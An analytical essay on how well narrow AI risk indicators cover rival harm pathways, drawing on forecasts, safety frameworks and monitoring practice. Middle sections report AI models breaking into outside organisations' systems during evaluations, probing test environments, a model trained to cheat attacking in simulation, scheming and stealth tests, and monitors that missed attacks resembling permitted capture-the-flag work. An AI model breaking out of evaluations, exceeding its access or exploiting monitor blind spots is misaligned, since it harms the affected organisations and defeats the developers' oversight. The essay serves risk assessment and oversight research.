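Intelligence agencies compare explanations using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then mark which explanations each piece is consistent with. They give little weight to evidence that fits every explanation, and they favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should make it harder to keep collecting support for a favourite theory. But simple marks don't show how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than another. A human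 expert might well own an open-weight model, so investigators who find one could mark it as consistent with both routes and ignore their best clue.

A controlled test gives little reason to rely on the method. In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

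### Surveys of experts

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The organisers had invited 135 people, mostly from leading research organisations in the field. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused such a catastrophe, then to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that happened:

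- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Several AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens ("other scenarios").

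The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But individual answers varied widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

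For the median respondent, the first three scenarios together made up half of the risk, so even a perfect indicator for all three would have missed about half of it. Opinions have probably changed a good deal since the survey, which took place more than two years before GPT-4's release. In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their probability for the first scenario since entering the field.

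Newer surveys are less helpful for comparing pathways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. Both are estimates of total risk across all pathways, so two people could give the same number while expecting completely different causes.

A much larger survey did cover separate scenarios. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 AI researchers took part in 2023, and the invitations obscured the topic so that people with strong opinions about it wouldn't be more likely to answer. Gizmodo reported that more than 80% had extreme or substantial concern about AI spreading misinformation. Majorities were similarly concerned about authoritarian control, economic inequality and engineered viruses. But these answers can't be used to rank pathways by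 probability, because concern also depends on severity. A researcher might be extremely concerned about misinformation because it is almost certain, and about engineered viruses because they could kill millions.

### Forecasts with and without a test result

A better way to evaluate an indicator is to ask people how likely the harm would be if the test came back clear. If the test is accurate, the answer is roughly the background risk, since only the rival pathways are left. Asking the same people how likely the harm would be if the test raised an alarm shows how much risk they think the monitored pathway adds.

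In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. According to a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study, the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that by early 2026 AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

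The 0.3% isn't quite a forecast for a clear reading, because the experts gave it without knowing the test result. It should be an average of the risk with an alarm and the risk without one. If $p$ is the probability of an alarm and $x$ is the risk after a clear reading, then:

$$0.3\% = p \times 1.5\% + (1 - p)\,x$$

If the experts put $p$ at 5%, the background risk $x$ is 0.24%; at 10% it is 0.17%, and at 20% it is zero. These figures are rough, because medians from a group don't have to be consistent with one another. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, which suggests a low $p$ and a background risk not far below 0.3%.

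The experts were wrong about the date, as OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Their own conditional forecast implied that the risk was then about 1.5%. Yet when the same institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups weren't identical, and some of the second may not have known about o3's result, but people may also overestimate how much a test result would change their minds.

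*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the later survey, which comes closer to forecasting the risk when the indicator gives no warning. Participants forecast the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, supposing that someone repeated Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if only 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did (with 5% succeeding without AI), and 1.3% if 50% did.

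The 0.3% is a rough estimate of background risk, and a very high success rate would add about one percentage point. However, the definition of an outbreak included accidental releases from laboratories, so some of the 0.3% has nothing to do with attackers. An indicator of how much AI helps novices would not detect those accidents.

In Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their forecast after learning that language models had not significantly helped novices in the original trial, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so most of the estimated risk remained. Forecasters could reasonably discount the trial result because the trial used models from mid-2025 and the forecast was for 2028.

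The forecasters had expected 27% of novices with language models to finish, but only 5.2% did in the trial. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) predicted 16%. This is one noisy result, but it is a reason not to assume that subject experts give the most accurate probabilities.

Conditional forecasts also reflect both what the condition would cause and what else it suggests is true. A forecaster told that AI matches top virologists will reasonably infer that weaker models have improved too. Part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore come from rival pathways, and safeguards on the tested model wouldn't remove that part.

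The experts in the 2025 study were fairly optimistic about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This is close to the baseline, so they apparently expected few attackers to succeed by switching routes. But screening blocks several routes at once, so the forecast doesn't show how well model safeguards would work alone.

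### How descriptions change estimates

All these forecasts depend partly on how the question describes the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and usually give a higher probability to a more detailed description of the same event. In one of their experiments, people estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

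Tversky and Koehler tested whether people might have taken the extra detail as a hint that these causes were common. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples who had as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. The digit couldn't be a hint about how common that family size was, but the estimates for different digits still added up to more than 100%.

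Analysts usually describe the monitored pathway in detail and refer to the rest as "some other way", so they tend to underestimate background risk and overestimate what a clear reading is worth. Splitting the rivals into specific cases, such as a human expert, a weaker model with software, or an attacker who trains for years, would probably raise the estimate of their combined risk. It could also raise that estimate too far, especially if the monitored pathway were not split as well.

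Analysts may overestimate the pathways even more when they receive evidence that doesn't favour any of them. *Support Theory* reports that people's estimates for separate possibilities add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and by a wider margin when the evidence is compatible with those possibilities. For example, an analyst who considered each route separately might raise the probability of both after the equipment purchase, although the purchase favours neither. The margin was smaller when people estimated frequencies, so it may help to ask "in how many of 1,000 similar cases?" It may also help to describe every pathway at about the same level of detail.

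Correcting analysts' estimates afterwards can also help. Both groups of analysts in the 2018 experiment gave higher probabilities to possibilities that the researchers had split up. When Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's estimates so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%, a far larger improvement than the training achieved.

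The residual category needs particular care, because the car mechanics in the fault-tree experiments gave it too little probability even when they could see it. The 2020 survey is a partial exception, because "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. But some respondents had particular scenarios in mind, most of them unpublished, so the 20% included pathways they already knew about and may have left little for those nobody had thought of.

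Analysts can use past surprises to set a starting figure for the residual category. If four of the last 20 AI incidents followed a pathway that wasn't on their list at the time, they could reasonably start at about 20%. This is only a rough guide, because minor incidents may differ from catastrophes, but it relies less on imagination than asking people which pathways they might have missed.

### Multiplying many stages

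Analysts tend to give a pathway a higher probability when they split it into variants and a lower one when they split it into required stages. They multiply the probabilities of the stages and rarely put any of them at 100%, so each added stage usually lowers the result. An analyst could therefore make one pathway look more likely than another just by splitting the first into variants and the second into stages.

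Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism can vary greatly with the odds assumed at each step. Mueller (2008) argues in *The Atomic Terrorist* that the likelihood is vanishingly small because terrorists would have to overcome a long series of independent barriers, such as obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret. If there are 20 barriers and terrorists have a one-in-three chance at each, they succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts. With an even chance at each barrier, they succeed about once in a million attempts, and with a 90% chance, 12% of the time.

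Matthew Bunn's model puts the risk of nuclear terrorism at just over 3% a year, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007). Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates ranging from one in three billion a year to more than one in two.

The main problem with multiplying the probabilities of each stage is that the stages usually aren't independent. Suppose an attack has ten barriers. One attacker in 100 is highly capable and has a 90% chance of passing each barrier, while the other 99 have a 30% chance. The average chance of passing a barrier is then 30.6%, and an analyst who multiplies this ten times will conclude that about one attacker in 140,000 succeeds. The correct figure is about one in 290, because almost everyone who gets past the early barriers is highly capable. Analysts can avoid this error by estimating the probability at each stage only for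 attackers who have passed all the earlier ones.

Attackers can also retry a stage or find a way around it, and an estimate that ignores this will be too low. Leaving out a required stage makes the estimate too high. So a long chain of stages doesn't always produce an underestimate, but its result is very sensitive to errors that repeat at every stage.

The absence of an attack since 2007 barely helps to settle the nuclear dispute. If the annual risk had been 3%, the chance of no attack in the following 19 years would have been 56%. If it had been one in three billion, the chance would have been almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is less than two, although the estimates differ by a factor of about 100 million. The absence of an attack is much stronger evidence against a 20% annual risk, under which the chance of no attack would have been 1.4%. Governments have spent billions of dollars on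 nuclear security, so the risk may have changed over the period.

### Verbal grades and numerical models

Given these difficulties, some analysts prefer to avoid numbers. Chin maps pathways without probabilities, and notes that people who model AI risks emphasize quantification less than those in finance do.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how two of the external reviewers assessed whether each body of evidence would be more expected if a claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses the same comparison as a number, but the reviewers used five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

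The reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at the kinds of stealth and situational awareness DeepMind tested, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. For example, DeepMind tested whether the model could covertly steer a person's decision. The reviewers considered this weak evidence about stealth because the model's persuasiveness or the person's lack of time could explain the outcome almost as well.

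The reviewers didn't publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, much of the evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. Overlap alone can make a calculation badly wrong. The reviewers thought that DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct ones. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 2, three would raise even odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Treating all 11 as independent would give 2,048 to 1, or 99.95%.

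The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said its outputs were not directly useful. A developer can't combine "weak confirmation" on one pathway with "moderate confirmation" on another to get a total risk, or compare either grade with a limit on risk.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a numerical model of one pathway, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. His model combines the number of people who could do this undetected, the share who would try, and the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic. He estimates the first two separately for people with different levels of training, which avoids some of the error that comes from averaging across attackers who differ.

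| | Current capability | AI gives substantial laboratory and planning help, without further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate of the annual probability | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| His 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Median of 11 outside reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The 0.15% is in effect an estimate of background risk from such small groups, since it covers attacks that don't need the new AI capabilities. It excludes states, larger groups and accidents, so the total background risk would be higher.

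The ranges for the two scenarios overlap, but comparing them is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, because some of the most uncertain factors, such as the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, are the same in both and cancel out. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that the new capabilities would multiply the risk several times, even if it is unsure how large the risk is.

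Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to analyze AI-enabled cyberattacks and demonstrate them with a case study of phishing. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which boxes stand for uncertain events and arrows show which events depend on which. Each box has a table that gives the probability of its event for every combination of outcomes of the events that lead into it. When analysts get evidence about one event, they use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others.

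For the biological attack, one box might be the overall pace of AI progress. Suppose there is a 40% chance that progress is fast, with these probabilities for the rest:

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| The leading model has the expertise | 40% | 5% |
| A weaker model with software is enough | 30% | 5% |

Before any test, there is a 15% chance that a weaker model with software is enough. If testing the leading model raises no alarm, the probability of fast progress falls to 30%, which lowers the weaker model's chance to 12%. An alarm would raise that chance to 26%. The network has no arrow from AI progress to the human expert pathway, so that pathway's probability doesn't change. Unlike a verbal grade, the network shows which rival pathways an indicator provides evidence about.

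A network could also represent several similar tests as depending on one underlying ability, so that analysts don't count them as independent. But analysts have to supply 32 probabilities for a box that depends on five yes-or-no events. The leaky noisy-OR formula would cut this to six if each cause works separately. A network also gives no probability to a pathway that nobody drew, unless it includes a residual category.

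Downes and Hobbs object to numerical risk estimates, at least for nuclear terrorism. They call it a "virtual risk", one that nobody can meaningfully quantify, and warn that misleading estimates have nevertheless influenced government decisions. They would use models to identify where experts disagree, as targets for further research, rather than to produce a final number.

Their warning about false precision is fair, but analysts who avoid numbers are still guessing. A government that relies on a clear reading because it considers other pathways "unlikely" has assumed that background risk is small. Stating that assumption as a number at least lets others check it. If the virologists had predicted only that language models would help novices "considerably", nobody could have said how wrong they were.

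Analysts can also use rough numbers to see which disagreements matter. Before the trial results, a quarter of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. In the running example, the monitored pathway contributes about one percentage point of risk. If background risk spanned the same range as those forecasts, a clear reading would remove over 99% of the total risk at the low end and only half at the high end.

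## How indicators can be redesigned to cover more pathways

A clear reading is worth more when less of the danger comes from pathways the indicator doesn't cover. Designers have five main ways to improve one, and each costs something in warning time, intrusiveness or false alarms. For the biological attack, they could look like this:

| Remedy | What analysts would do |
|---|---|
| Monitor a step that all pathways share | Screen orders for dangerous materials |
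| Monitor nearer to the harm | Look for early cases of an unusual disease |
| Use one indicator per pathway | Test the leading model, test weaker models with biological software, and watch for attempts to recruit experts |
| Monitor the assumption that no rival pathway is open | Regularly pay a team to look for a route that doesn't use the leading model |
| Narrow the claim | Report only that the leading model, without other software, lacks expert knowledge |

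### Monitoring a shared step

An imperfect indicator on a step that all pathways share can be more useful than a perfect indicator on a single pathway. Every minimal cut set includes intent and materials, and materials are much easier to observe. Suppose the estimated risk for a year is about 2%, including a background risk of 1%, and screening catches 80% of attackers when they place an order. If investigators check that year's suspicious orders and find no attacker, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. A perfect test showing that the model lacks the capability would lower it only to 1%.

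The main drawbacks are false alarms and intrusion. If suppliers handle a million relevant orders a year and screening wrongly flags one in 1,000, investigators would have to look into 1,000 innocent customers each year. If a real attacker turns up in one year out of ten, they would catch one about every 12 years, after roughly 12,500 false alarms. Screening also gives less warning than testing a model before release, since someone who is already ordering materials may be only weeks from using them. Fewer pathways may involve buying the materials than it seems, because an attacker could steal them or make them from ingredients that nobody screens.

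Inside a company, a scheming AI model and a careless one would both need access to important systems before they could do severe harm. A register of which AI systems hold which permissions would cover both pathways, and the company could keep it without reading anyone's messages.

### Monitoring nearer to the harm

Looking for early cases of disease covers every route to an outbreak, including accidental leaks and routes that nobody has thought of. But it only works once people are already ill. If cases double every three days, spotting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 1,000 gains about ten days. That may be enough time to isolate patients, but not to develop a vaccine.

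A late warning is less of a problem when the response is automatic. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It intervenes at nearly the last step before harm, whatever the model's reasons for acting.

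False alarms can make such monitors unusable where the danger is greatest. Anthropic doesn't run its usual cybersecurity classifiers during cybersecurity tests, because they flag too much of the intended work. But exempting that work can let through attacks that resemble it. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions in the company's coding product, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the monitor's instructions allow ordinary capture-the-flag activity, which the attack resembled.

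### One indicator per pathway

Separate indicators show which pathway is opening, so a government can respond to that one, and tests of weaker models with software can give as much warning as tests of the leading model. But false alarms add up. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The total false-alarm rate would be lower if the indicators tended to raise false alarms together, for instance because they all relied on the same faulty software. Analysts could lower it by making each indicator stricter. Cutting each indicator's false-alarm rate to 0.5% would bring the total down to about 5%, but stricter indicators usually miss more real dangers.

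Analysts could instead act only when at least two indicators raise an alarm, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. But this would lose some of the added coverage, because a rival pathway may set off only its own indicator.

People also stop believing alarms. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. Anthropic found that in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

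Of the three indicators for the attack, expert recruitment would be the most intrusive to monitor, because investigators would have to watch scientists who have done nothing wrong. Even a large set of indicators covers only the pathways that somebody has listed.

### Monitoring the assumption

An analyst who relies on monitoring one capability assumes that attackers have no practical route without it. The analyst can test this by giving a team a few months and the best public tools, but no access to the leading model, and seeing whether the team can complete a harmless task of similar difficulty. The team can choose any route, including one the analyst hasn't listed.

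If a team succeeded, that would show the assumption is false, possibly long before an attack. Failure is weaker evidence, because if a route is open and three independent teams each have an even chance of finding it, all three will miss it one time in eight. The work is also expensive, and the results would have to stay secret if they amounted to instructions for an attack.

Simpler assumptions are easier to monitor. Some outside partners test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic now asks them to verify before every evaluation that the environment is configured correctly. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise is solvable in principle. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if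 the model turns out to have access.

This kind of monitoring is uncommon because it requires a written record of the assumptions to be monitored. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al.) notes that assessors often don't document their assumptions systematically, even though a whole safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions fail.

### Narrowing the claim

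The easiest remedy is for developers to make narrower claims. A developer could report that in August 2026 the model, without other software, could not advise a novice as well as an expert could, rather than that the model poses little risk of a biological attack. This change adds no false alarms and doesn't intrude on anyone, but it makes people safer only if a reader realises that the other pathways are unmonitored and does something about them.

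Developers may have to make weaker claims in any case. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model could sabotage people's work, so that its argument didn't depend entirely on the conclusion that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

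### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It distinguishes an indicator, meaning a behaviour that could signal a loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how serious they are:

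| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
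| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

This covers more pathways than a test of stealth does. For example, a model that competently pursues the wrong goal counts even if it hides nothing. But it gives less warning, because the level rises only after researchers or users have seen something go wrong. If the first serious incident were a catastrophe, the level could jump straight from 2 to 5.

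The levels are also hard to apply. The 2026 incidents happened during controlled evaluations, which suggests Level 1, but they affected real companies, which suggests Level 2, and measurable harm appears under Level 4. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in both experiments and production, so the lowest levels may no longer be very useful.

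A low indicator level could also mean that few people are looking. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July 2026 hadn't noticed that its models had broken into their systems. Because all seven indicators are behaviours of AI systems, the framework would probably also miss gradual disempowerment by AI that does what people ask. Detecting that would require measures of human influence.

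### Anthropic's transcript search and new tests

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts also looked for outcomes instead of capabilities. Anthropic had missed the fourth incident in its earlier search because it hadn't identified all the transcripts in which a model had internet access. The new search began by scanning every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had these signs. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

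Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't show that the search would find nearly everything. A search that missed one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time. The search's designers also knew about those incidents, so finding them is an easier test than finding unknown ones.

The first step may be the larger weakness, because a model that damaged an internal system, or put a flaw into software that somebody released later, might leave no sign of internet access, in which case Claude would never review the transcript. The search also gives no advance warning of the incidents it finds. It is still a good way to look for pathways that no one predicted, because the reviewers don't have to know why a model would cause harm.

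Anthropic has also made its simulations of the incidents, including the misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise, a standard check before release. These close a gap, but they cover only pathways that have already caused trouble. A model could pass them and still be reckless when managing a payment system, for instance. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain and plans to add tests with much longer tasks and groups of agents.

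In one test, a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face breach, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect the behaviour in at least one model, so a pass is more informative than it would be if every model had passed.

### What developer frameworks and the EU Code cover

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) lists three kinds of risk that Google's framework left out: mistakes, harm from the interaction of several AI systems, and combinations of misuse and misalignment. Google published version 3.1 of the framework ten days before the date on the review, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest version in July.

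Version 3.1 doesn't fill these gaps. Google's four domains are weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a new combined domain for AI research and misalignment. None is about mistakes or interacting AI systems. In the combined domain, Google recognises that AI that can speed up AI research could increase the risks from misuse, misalignment and changes in society. That comes closer to covering combinations, but Google doesn't describe a case in which someone misuses a misaligned model.

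Google added an earlier warning level for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind's safety case used the stealth of the most skilled humans as its threshold, whereas the new level uses the ability to get around *basic* oversight. This should give more warning of scheming, but the level still requires both stealth and situational awareness, so a model that lacks either could stay below it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall, partly because it adds earlier levels like this one.

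The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is broader. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, taking into account how a model tends to behave and what its surroundings let it do.

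| Pathway | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as loss of control |
| Mistakes by AI with broad permissions | No | Partly, since reliance and access count, but the threshold concerns sabotage | Not one of the four, but companies must consider what a model's surroundings allow |
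| Gradual disempowerment | No | Only where heavy reliance creates a chance of sabotage | Not one of the four, though a company could identify it as a further risk |

Anthropic also addresses the possibility that a small group could use AI to take power. It recommends that once AI can automate research, developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with it.

The biggest omission is the human expert who helps an attacker without AI. This is probably unavoidable, because all three documents are mainly about risks from a company's own models. The documents differ in how they treat other companies' models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to gather information that doesn't depend on their own model, and its suggested methods include studying what other models on the market can do. Google counts the availability of similar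 models with weaker safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. That may be true of the release, but the availability of those models also raises the background risk.

### When a clear reading should expire

A developer can keep a narrow indicator from misleading people by stating in advance what would make a clear reading out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends something similar, which is that a safety case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For a model that a developer has tested for biological expertise, reasonable conditions would include:

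- **Tools:** someone connects the model to specialist biological software, laboratory robots or a much longer memory.
- **Permissions:** the model gets internet access, credentials, money to spend, or the right to change live systems.
- **Uses:** people start relying on it for work that used to have human review, or let it run unattended.
- **Run-time computation:** users can spend, say, ten times as much on a task as the testers did.
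- **Outside changes:** a weaker public model succeeds at the same tasks with software, or a near miss reveals a new pathway.

When one of these conditions occurs, the test result may still be correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the risk of harm is low. After each change, developers should also compare the system with the version they originally tested, since small additions can add up.

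Current rules only partly work this way. Google reassesses a new version of a model if it has gained significant capabilities that could undermine the case for releasing it, so giving an unchanged model new permissions wouldn't trigger a reassessment. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks. The condition for internal models could cover new permissions if Anthropic notices how they change the risks.

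The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to covering more pathways. It tells companies to run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define, and suggests basing those points on factors such as user access, run-time computation or what a model can do in its surroundings. A company also has to reassess its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is good reason to think the framework has become inadequate, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model.

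A clear reading also needs a time limit, because background risk can grow without any single event that people notice. If background risk starts at $b_0$ and doubles every $D$ years, it reaches a limit of $b_{\max}$ after:

$$T = D \times \log_2 \frac{b_{\max}}{b_0}$$

Suppose a government is willing to rely on a clear reading while background risk is below 0.5%, and that risk starts at 0.1%. If the risk doubles every year, the government can rely on the reading for about two years and four months. If the risk doubles every four months, it can rely on the reading for only about nine months, and an annual review would come too late. The government would have to estimate the doubling time, but even a rough estimate is better than treating the reading as permanent.

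Expiry conditions can also be too sensitive. If a product changes 50 times a year and a full retest takes three weeks, the testers will never catch up. They could run a quick check after each change and repeat the full test only if the quick check's results differ from earlier ones. A company could also program its access system to refuse any permission the original assessment didn't cover until someone responsible has reviewed it. This would slow some work but cause almost no false alarms.

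### The case for a few narrow indicators

Broader monitoring can be worse because its results are harder to reproduce. Different testers can repeat a narrow test of a definite question, but two careful analysts could disagree for months about whether society is losing influence to AI. Anthropic concedes a similar problem with its own more flexible approach, under which developers submit arguments instead of running fixed tests, because one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

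Narrow indicators have also been relatively easy to agree on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Laws in California, New York and the EU also built on these frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says one of the original aims was to build common knowledge about AI risks, partly by tying capabilities to threat models. A company might well have refused a commitment as vague as "monitor all pathways".

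The strongest practical argument for narrow indicators is that they can trigger a specific action. If a model passes a test of biological expertise, its developer can add safeguards against biological misuse before release. Nobody can tell what to do from a general warning that risk has increased, and a company under commercial pressure will find such a warning easier to ignore.

These advantages depend on the test giving a clear result, and Anthropic's difficulty with its research threshold shows that a test may not. They also matter more when the test is used as an alarm than when it is meant to give a clear reading. A regulator could reasonably keep four narrow tests with fixed consequences and use incident searches and broader studies to decide when to replace one. If each test had a 5% yearly false-alarm rate, four independent tests would give at least one false alarm in about 19% of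 years, less than half the rate for ten.
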